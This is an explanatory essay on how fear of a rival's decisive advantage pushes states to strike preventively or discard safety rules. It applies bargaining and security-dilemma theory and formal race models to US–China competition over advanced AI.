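# Preemption Pressure: How Fear of a Rival's Decisive Advantage Leads States to Strike First or Discard Rules

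## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Preemption pressure is the incentive a state has to act now, by force or by dropping rules, because it expects that waiting will leave it worse off. The pressure can come from a rival's army that may attack next week, a railway that will let the rival move troops faster in three years, or a weapon that only the rival has. The claim has two forms. In one, a state that fears a rival's coming advantage attacks before the advantage arrives. In the other, the state stays at peace but drops rules that slow its own effort, such as an arms treaty, a domestic law, a safety duty or a public promise. The general name for such rules, whether a state or a company accepts them, is regulatory restraint.

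According to Levy's *Preventive War*, a political scientist's introduction to the subject, historians have found the reasoning behind such attacks in decisions for war over nearly three thousand years. Writers on AI now apply it to the contest between the United States and China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that a bid for an AI breakthrough could tempt rivals to sabotage it or attack data centres "before their window closes". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss both the danger of war and a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, trace both dangers to a foreign government's belief that American AI threatens its survival, which may lead it to attack or to develop its own AI recklessly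 to keep pace.

### Preemption and prevention

People often use "preemptive" for two different decisions. Preemption is an attack by a state that believes a rival will attack it within days or weeks. Prevention is an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when no attack by that rival is imminent. Levy distinguishes the two by motive as well as timing. A preemptor wants the advantage of moving first in a war it believes is coming anyway. A preventer wants to forestall a shift in power, reasoning that war is "better now than later". Preemptors therefore do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want war in the short term to avoid a worse one later.

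Four cases from the Middle East show the difference between preemption and prevention. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 was preemption, because Israeli leaders believed that an Egyptian attack was close. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981 was prevention, because it was meant to keep Iraq from building a bomb in later years. In October 1973 Israeli leaders learned hours ahead that Egypt and Syria would attack, but chose not to preempt. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, mainly citing fear of a future Iraqi nuclear weapon. This was a preventive war, but officials presented it as preemptive.

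Governments have a motive to confuse prevention with preemption, because they can avoid most of the argument over prevention by passing it off as preemption. According to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, preemption is uncontroversial and prevention is not, and officials and many analysts had mixed them up. *Preemptive and Preventive War* quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who counted the old distinction among the casualties of September 11.

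The same mix-up occurs in writing on AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call an attack on data centres "preemptive" if it comes before superintelligence exists. In Levy's terms it would be prevention, because the attacker fears the power its rival will have later, not an imminent strike. But if the technology advanced so fast that a rival's lead could become unbeatable within weeks, a state considering prevention would have as little time as one considering preemption to check its intelligence, find allies or negotiate.

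Vergara's *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* instead calls a war preemptive when the enemy is certain to commit an unjust violation of rights, however near or far off. This definition may suit Vergara's subject, the moral question of just cause, but it is less useful for explaining decisions. Leaders who strike have every reason to say they were certain, whereas an attack they expected on a particular day usually leaves traces in warnings and orders.

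Levy treats prevention as a motive or a strategy rather than a kind of war, because most wars have several causes, and knows of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. This matters for any attempt to count preventive wars. Levy also reserves "preventive war" for military force. Covert action, a faster arms programme, new allies and economic revival are other ways to respond to the same decline. Preemption pressure can lead a state to launch a missile strike on a data centre, which is prevention by Levy's standard; to launch a secret cyberattack on one, which is a borderline case; or to drop a safety rule to speed up research, which belongs in the same category as a faster arms programme.

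Debates about AI regulation often use "preemption" in an unrelated sense taken from American law, where it means that federal rules displace state ones.

### The security dilemma

States can come under this pressure even when none of them wants to conquer anybody. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that same fleet could raid other countries' coasts, cut their trade and isolate their colonies. Before the First World War, the Germans knew that their own trade and colonies were vulnerable to it. When Germany built a powerful fleet too, British ministers called it an offensive weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thinks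 they were right that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but that the British often overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany.

The dilemma alone does not make states act immediately. Jervis argues that it is worst when misplaced trust would do a state serious harm. A state that could survive a surprise attack or a broken bargain can wait to see what the other side does, while one that a single blow could destroy may have to act on the first ambiguous sign.

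The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb centred on how vulnerable the United States was. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. Jervis's general rule is that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are.

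A rival's good intentions today do not remove the fear, because leaders change their minds or lose office, and no government can bind its successors. In one version of this, which scholars call the commitment problem, a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. In formal models, this problem can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other.

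### Decisive advantage and the AI that might bring it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and to keep that position. Most shifts in power fall short of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as technological and other superiority great enough to allow complete domination of the world. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) more specifically requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. Patell and Guest, who write about states, apply the term to a state that can get its way across all levers of power indefinitely.

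How large the lead would have to be to be decisive depends mostly on nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent still worked, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also cancel that deterrent. Only the monopoly is fully decisive, because a rival with a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, could still do unbearable damage to a state that tried to dominate it.

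The fear also depends on how long a state expects its rival's lead to last. Levy expects states to attack more readily when a shift in power looks permanent than when it looks temporary. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought Germany's gains would be temporary, and this belief was a major reason for appeasement. A government that expects to catch up with a rival's AI in a few years has a similar reason to wait.

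The argument also uses three terms about AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks; a few researchers say it already exists. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI does most AI research, and it might quickly turn AGI into superintelligence.

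*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in a decisive advantage expect it to arise. They expect AI systems to take over the research that improves AI, so that the supply of human experts no longer limits the pace. Each improved system then helps build a better one, and may also ease shortages of computing power by speeding up the design and production of chips. This widens the gap between the leader and everyone else until even a small initial lead becomes impossible to close. The leader can also use its systems for weapons research, for example on cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues think early stages of this research loop are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

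Whether a state gains a decisive advantage depends heavily on how quickly AI increases its military strength. Katzke and Futerman point out that an advantage is always relative, so if the increase were gradual, other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a huge lead is also unlikely as long as a capable rival can steal the leader's model. They add that nations that see themselves falling behind may turn to sabotage or even missile strikes, which could also keep the leader from gaining the advantage. This last possibility offers little reassurance about war, because it involves an attack.

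### Five premises

Fear of a decisive advantage leads to an attack or a discarded rule only if several things hold at once. All of them concern what leaders believe:

1. They believe that a decisive advantage is possible.
2. They believe that the rival may get it first.
3. They do not trust the rival's promises about what it would do with it.
4. They think that attack, sabotage or haste would work.
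5. They think the cost bearable.

Patell and Guest describe three doubts a foreign government may have early in this chain: whether AI can yield such an advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether Washington would use it to destroy another country's independence. Any of these doubts lowers the pressure. Reassurance can therefore work even if it falls well short of proof, provided it keeps the adversary from seeing war as the better choice.

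The actual state of the technology matters only through what leaders believe about it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, treats China as a competent observer with advanced espionage, whose beliefs about American superintelligence would be close to the truth but not exact. Influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that scaling up language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might fail to act against a real danger. An attack to stop a breakthrough that was never coming is just as possible in principle.

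Military planners routinely assess whether force would work and what the consequences would be. Levy's questions about a limited strike are how likely the victim is to retaliate, how much the strike would destroy, and how soon the victim could rebuild. If the strike would gain only a few years' delay, it may not be worth the risk. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, argues that the prospects for using force against AI development are poor. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have an obvious threshold for deciding when to launch.

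States have often stopped somewhere along this chain. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union or China from getting nuclear weapons. Levy quotes Bismarck, who compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death".

The attacker can also be the leading state, if it fears losing its lead in the next few years. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

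Dropping a rule usually has milder immediate consequences than attacking. A government that waives a safety test or leaves a treaty may face protests at home and imitation abroad, while one that bombs the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival may face retaliation the same day. Leaders who hold all five beliefs only weakly might therefore still discard rules, but they would probably have to hold them strongly before they attacked.

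Political time horizons widen the difference. Levy notes that elected leaders suffer the political consequences of a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors, which tends to hold them back from preventive war. The same short horizon encourages leaders to discard safety rules, because the gain in speed comes now and any accident comes later. The later harm could outweigh the gain, and Rendall and colleagues fear that hasty development could end with people losing control of AI altogether.

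A government that discards rules to feel safer can also become less likely to strike first but more likely to be attacked. In Levy's account, a declining state has less reason to fight if it can build up its own strength instead, so a government that can keep pace by discarding rules should feel less need to strike. Its rival, however, sees it rushing to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that justifies the rush, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, would also give the rival grounds to attack.

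## Why a feared shift in power can lead to war

Fear of a rival does not by itself explain an attack, because war destroys things the two sides could have kept and shared, and the frightened state could bargain or wait instead. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have tried to explain why attacking can look better than bargaining or waiting, even to leaders who dislike war and calculate well.

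### Fear of being struck first

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, starts with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot. Each further guess seems to add a reason to fire.

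Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the RAND paper behind that chapter, concluded that such a chain of guesses cannot by itself drive two rational players to attack. Schelling gives each player 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack at once, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack and −0.5 for suffering one, so peace is the best result for both. He then adds a known chance that a player attacks anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 0.2 on each side, then against an opponent who plans to hold back, holding back has an expected value of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 0.8, holding back has an expected value of 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

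While the chance is below 0.5 for both players, the fear does not grow, however long each thinks about what the other is thinking, because each can see that the other has no reason to attack. If the chance rises above 0.5 for even one of them, both attack.

Fear multiplies if people act out of nervousness. For example, a householder's trembling hand frightens a burglar, and the burglar's visible fright makes the householder more afraid. Fear can also multiply when a committee decides whether to strike first, because a greater danger of attack persuades more members to favor striking and makes a majority more likely.

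Warning systems can have the same effect even when everyone stays calm. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which raises the risk that it launches its forces on a false alarm. Its rival notices the higher risk and does the same. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they put both sides in more danger. If the two were equally likely to attack deliberately, they would even be better off agreeing to have no warning systems. Schelling saw little hope of enforcing an agreement to make alerts less sensitive, because sensitivity depends largely on how officers will judge evidence in a future emergency, which inspectors cannot observe. He thought it might be easier for each side to visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or for the richer side to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system.

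### The stag hunt and the four situations

Jervis illustrates the same fear with Rousseau's stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they trap the stag and all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. No hunter has a reason to leave unless he doubts the others. But he may worry that another hunter is impulsive or distrusts a third, and voicing that worry makes everyone more likely to leave.

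Real planners have reasoned similarly. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. The memorandum recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

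Jervis argues that the danger of such doubts depends largely on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and on whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from preparations to attack. These two factors combine to produce four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The security dilemma is milder, because new arms add more to one state's safety than they take from its rival's. Most periods of history resemble this. |
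| **Attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming anyone, but conquest may be easy. A rival's purchase of attacking weapons gives warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy attacking weapons, and aggressors give themselves away by buying them. |

Before the First World War, most European leaders expected a short war with limited losses. They thought the army that moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain a permanent lead. But navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications favoured the defender, so they prepared to defend themselves. By 1939 the British and French thought the defender had the advantage on land too, so their armies took up defensive positions and may have missed a chance to attack while the Germans were busy in Poland.

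Nuclear weapons in effect favor the defender, even though nobody can block them, because a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked, removes the gain from attacking. Jervis adds that missiles on submarines are less provocative than missiles on land, because land-based missiles can destroy each other in a first strike, while submarine missiles cannot easily find and hit other submarines. A technology that made submarines easy to find and hit would therefore bring back the incentive to strike first, even if its owner wanted only protection.

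The theory's weakness is that the balance between attack and defence is hard to measure. European leaders in 1914 wrongly believed that attack had the advantage, as trenches and machine guns soon showed. Jervis thinks they could have had the doubly stable situation if they had understood their own weapons. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early studies concluded that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later studies cast doubt on that.

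It is also hard to sort weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. Egypt could not have attacked in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis replies that some cases are clear, such as forts, which are defensive, and weapons that depend on surprise, which are offensive. Software that finds security flaws is ambiguous, because it helps both engineers repair flaws and intruders exploit them.

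### What stops the two sides from settling

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that arguments from the security dilemma leave out bargaining. Two states that fear each other can still negotiate, and if they could agree in advance to the outcome a war would produce, both would avoid the losses of fighting. Explaining war between rational states therefore requires identifying what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

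Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 to each (half of 100, less 10). Each will accept any peaceful division that gives it at least 40, and many divisions give both states that much. Peace is possible because war would waste 20, which the two can share if they don't fight.

The result holds if the prize can be divided and leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's fate. Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

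Secrets can block a settlement. In 1904 Japanese leaders knew much better than the Russians how well their army could fight. The Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Russia held out for terms that only a weaker Japan would have accepted, and the two went to war.

Better information might prevent a war caused by secrecy, but it can also bring a war closer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims during 1939 and was less willing to satisfy him as a result. In the standard models that explain war by secrecy, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants always prefers to concede it. Powell concludes that some wars need another explanation, and argues that they happen because states cannot make credible promises.

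### When striking first pays

One such promise is a promise not to attack. Take the same prize of 100 and the same costs of 10, but suppose that whichever state strikes first wins with probability 0.65. Striking first is then worth 55 to either state, so neither will accept less, and the prize cannot be divided to give both that much. The threshold is a probability of 0.60, at which each state needs exactly 50 and only an even split satisfies both.

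The two states would still be better off together with the even split, which gives them a total of 100. If one strikes first, it can expect 55 and its victim 25, for a total of 80. But a state that keeps the bargain risks being the victim. Fearon compares the two to gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Rivals who meet repeatedly can often learn to cooperate by punishing each other's betrayals, but a gunslinger who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate.

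By the same arithmetic, a state may break a treaty or a shared safety rule if breaking it first is worth 55 and keeping it is worth 50. But a state usually survives a rival's breach and can respond by breaking the agreement too. The prospect of that response can keep states in an arms agreement, though it would not restrain the gunslingers. It would lose most of its deterrent effect if the first breach could win a decisive advantage.

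Not every advantage for the attacker has this effect. Fearon shows that if attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of possible deals narrows but no commitment problem arises. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war may become less likely, because leaders who care most about survival will avoid the gamble. This conflicts with the common view, which Jervis shares, that an advantage for the attacker makes war more likely.

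Fearon also doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to rule out every deal. Even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that one side would attack regardless of any agreement, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly make other problems worse. If the first striker's chance of winning in the example is 0.55, each side needs at least 45. Divisions between 45 and 55 still work, but that range is half as wide as before, so a modest misjudgement of the other side's demands is more likely to end in war.

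### The promise a rising state cannot keep

Preventive war involves a different promise. Suppose state A is stronger today, but state B is rising. They have 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow, and the winner of a war today would take both. A would win with probability 0.6 and lose 10 in the fighting either way, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A.

If A waits, it can receive at most the whole 100 today. Tomorrow B will be stronger and will offer A only what A could get by fighting then. If A's chance of winning has fallen to 0.5, that offer is 40, so A can get up to 140 from peace and has no reason to attack. If A's chance has fallen to 0.1, a war tomorrow would be worth nothing to A, so B will offer nothing. A can then get at most 100 from peace, so it attacks today. The threshold is 0.2, where A can get at most 110 from peace, the same as from attacking today.

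A rising state, B, would promise its rival, A, a better share later to avoid being attacked now, but A has no way to hold B to that promise. War can follow even though neither side misjudges the other's strength or motives. In Fearon's account, A fights because of the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger, and it doesn't need to fear that B will attack it later. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders had reason to fear what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans, and no Russian promise of restraint there would have been believable.

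A rising state can sometimes escape the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation," a power that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. Fearon interprets this as a way to reduce their reason to attack it.

The attack in the example depends on two assumptions. One is that a war today also decides tomorrow's outcome. If B recovered from its defeat and was as strong tomorrow as it would have been without the war, fighting would be worth only 50 to A, and A would do better to take the 100 and wait. So it matters whether a strike ends a rival's programme or delays it by a few years. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a related criticism of theories of the commitment problem, arguing that an account of why fighting starts should also explain how it can end.

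The other assumption is that B dictates tomorrow's terms. If B would also lose 10 by going to war, it could expect 80 from fighting tomorrow, so A could get up to 20 by bargaining well. Peace would then be worth up to 120 to A, more than the 110 it gets from attacking.

### Powell's general condition

Powell gives a condition for war that does not depend on who makes the offers. It compares two quantities. One is how much the rising side's expected gain from fighting grows between one period and the next. The other is the bargaining surplus, meaning what is left of the total once each side has received what it could get by force. If the growth is larger than the surplus, no believable offer can keep the peace. In symbols:

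δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ is what the rising side can secure by force, M₂ is what the declining side can secure by force, B is the total value of everything they have to divide, now and later, and δ is the weight they give to the next period.

The condition is simpler for patient states that expect to go on dividing benefits indefinitely. A preventive war follows if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the benefits that survives a war, exceeds the share the war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a shift of about 11 percentage points in one period is enough. The shift must exceed 50 points if war destroys a third, and no shift is large enough if it destroys half or more. By this arithmetic, a preventive war between states with secure nuclear forces makes no sense unless the attacker expects to avoid retaliation.

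The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the same shift is spread over many periods, the rising side can offer its rival a series of concessions, each small enough to be credible.

Powell then shows that preemption fits the same condition. If a state keeps talking when it could strike, it gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. The condition also covers disputes over sources of strength. Two states can divide open country bit by bit without a war because each concession changes the military balance only slightly, but giving up a mountain pass could change the balance all at once.

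A war can also start without any shift in power, if holding off a rival year after year costs more than fighting it once. Powell's example is a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a Soviet nuclear attack, but worried that the endless expense might drive the country to war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider starting the war itself at the best moment.

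### Attacks on states that were not arming

These models mostly treat the shift in power as something that happens on its own, as when one economy grows faster than another. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large, rapid shifts caused by uneven economic growth "exceedingly rare". In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts come from a decision to arm, such as starting a nuclear weapons programme.

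A state deciding whether to arm will consider how its rival would respond. If the rival is certain to see the programme and would attack to stop it, the state does better not to start, and peace holds. But if the state could hide the programme, its rival may attack on suspicion, sometimes when the state is not arming at all. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that was not arming, because a government with a reliable way to strike will use it on weaker evidence.

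The example of A and B shows that a state may attack on weak evidence. Suppose A's chance of winning tomorrow will fall to 0.1 if B has a secret programme and stay at 0.6 if it has none. An innocent B, which would also lose 10 in a war, would give up at most 80 today to avoid one. Accepting this would bring A another 50 tomorrow if B is innocent and nothing more if B has a programme. Attacking is worth 110, so A does better to attack once it thinks a programme more than 40 per cent likely. At 45 per cent, for example, A would attack even though B is probably innocent.

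### Divided governments and the limits of theory

All these calculations treat a state as one person. Fearon does so deliberately but acknowledges that this leaves out something important, since leaders may enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Powell models one version of the problem, in which a faction in power expects to lose office if it settles a dispute and to keep office if it wins a war. The faction may then choose to fight even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. Levy's point about elected leaders has the opposite implication, because leaders who can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors have a reason to put off war.

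Leaders may also reason less well than the models assume. If a rival refuses to back down, a rational leader should sometimes conclude that the rival is militarily stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader drawing that conclusion in a crisis, although leaders often revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight.

Even an accurate model shows only that a war could happen, not how often such wars happen. Fearon accepts that states always have secrets and never have a world government to enforce their promises, so neither fact can explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. The explanation must come from things that vary, such as the speed of a shift and the losses from fighting. Powell warns that once states have secrets, almost any behaviour is consistent with some version of a bargaining model, so it is hard to rule out an explanation by logic alone.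 Models built for AI add a choice between speed and safety, and Fearon wrote about AGI in a 2025 paper, but any such model has the same limit.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how often the preventive motive has led to war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself. Both could be right if the motive was common but led to war only in combination with other causes.

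## Mathematical models of a race between states for AI

The bargaining models explain when a state will fight a rival that is growing stronger. Models of an AI race mostly concern the earlier choice of how much safety to give up to finish first. Some also include sabotage or war.

### Safety as a cost in a race

Later modellers build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At the maximum enmity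 of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A small µ means that a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting corners. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses this level of safety, or full safety if the result is above 1:

s = µ / (e × n)

When two teams have maximum enmity and µ = 2, both choose full safety, so there is no risk of disaster. With five such teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60 per cent.

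The risk also rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, it goes from zero to 33 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and to 42 per cent if everyone's capability is public. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead.

Both effects have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. If µ and enmity are both low, making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

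These teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other's choices. The model therefore leaves out the main use of information in arms control, which is to let each side check whether the other is keeping their agreement.

### When accelerating is the dominant choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race between two countries. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk, without knowing what the other has chosen. The country that builds AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer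 a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If its rival accelerates, a country always does better by accelerating too, because it loses c either way. When the inequality holds, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated.

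Suppose A is 100, B is 0, x is 0.1 and c is 25. The left side of the inequality is then 40, so both countries race. In the table, the first number in each cell is country 1's expected payoff and the second is country 2's.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 50, 50 | −15, 65 |
| **Country 1 races** | 65, −15 | 25, 25 |

Now suppose c is 45. Racing alone brings 45, less than the 50 from joint restraint, so if both countries are holding back, neither has a reason to start racing. But if both are racing, neither has a reason to stop, since each gets 5 by racing and would get −35 by stopping alone. Greater danger makes restraint possible here but does not guarantee it, because the prisoner's dilemma has become Rousseau's stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate only if it expects the other to.

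### Three changes that make restraint pay

Restraint can also become stable with c still at 25, if one of the other assumptions changes.

The matrix assumes that the winner takes everything. Suppose instead that a treaty guarantees the loser 20 of the 100 and the winner keeps 80. Racing alone is then worth 49, while joint restraint is still worth 50. A fairly small share for the loser is enough to remove the incentive to race alone here, because the risk of disaster already cancels most of the gain from racing.

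The matrix also assumes that both countries suffer the disaster, whichever one caused it. If a country that raced alone had to pay for its rival's losses as well as its own, its cost would be 50 instead of 25, and racing alone would be worth only 40. But it would be difficult to collect that payment from a state that had just built AGI.

Under either change, two countries that are already racing still have no reason to stop unless each expects the other to stop too. It helps if cheating is visible, because a country that holds back can then respond if the other cheats.

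Abraham and colleagues study this by having the countries choose whether to race or hold back in every round until AGI arrives. Under one rule, both hold back until one cheats, and then both race permanently. Suppose cheating is discovered after one round and the rounds before AGI bring no other gains or losses. A cheater's expected payoff is 65 if AGI arrives during that round and 25 if it does not. Restraint yields 50, so it is better than cheating as long as there is less than a 62.5 per cent chance that AGI arrives before the other country can respond.

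Restraint also depends on what countries earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. If countries had to choose one pace and keep to it, and AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint would hold if careful development earned at least 1.7 more per round than racing alone. If the chance were 50 per cent, careful development would have to earn at least 15 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far off.

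*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models verified restraint between two countries, similarly finds that an agreement lasts only while each country could still answer a secret advance by the other. This period is shorter when the two countries are more alike, but cheaper monitoring and faster responses can extend it. The model also gives some support to governments that want to discard rules. If the follower keeps racing, rules that lower the leader's own probability of causing a catastrophe, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, can raise the overall probability of one.

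### Why a worse disaster may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. Two states choose when to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and otherwise each state suffers a loss of D. The state that deploys first is the leader, and the follower receives a share S of the prize:

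Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), and D does not appear in that threshold.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.5, S is 0 and D is 100. A state prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 20. If the prize is 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50. A state that expects its rival to deploy will therefore try to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did. The prize would have to reach 120 to justify the risk for the leader alone, and 220 for the two states together. If D rises to 1,000, the threshold for deploying first stays at 20, but the leader would need a prize of 1,020 to justify the risk. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the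 disaster gets worse.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. A state that waits survives because the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, so waiting is worth about zero. Striking is better than waiting only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With the same numbers, this threshold is 120, and it rises to 1,020 when D is 1,000, so the prospect of a worse nuclear war does deter an attack.

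But this contrast depends on what each state expects its rival to do. The rival in Tan's nuclear example stays peaceful if left alone, while the rival in the AGI race deploys. A state convinced that nuclear missiles were about to be launched at it would not escape disaster by waiting either. Schelling analysed this fear of surprise attack. The value of c cancels out in the same way in Abraham and colleagues' matrix, where racing against a rival that is certain to race is worth 40 more than holding back. Tan explains that the two models differ because the RAND countries choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already in it and expect each other to accelerate.

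Worry about safety can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of controlling its own AGI but that its rival has only a 45 per cent chance. With D at 100, the threshold for deploying first falls from 20 to 10, and a larger D would lower it further. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and therefore doubts that a limited AI accident would slow the race, since each side might conclude that it must reach AGI before a rival it considers careless.

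Tan's remedies are much more demanding than the changes to the matrix. A state would have to post a deposit of twice D before deploying, which Tan admits nobody could afford, or the follower would need a guaranteed share of about 45 per cent in the example above. Verification calms the race while the rival is far from ready, but it can intensify the race near the end, when a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

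In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, danger does restrain the players. The paper models two firms but suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome (among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race) is "pacing", in which the leader slows down to let safety research catch up. At levels in between, either outcome can be stable.

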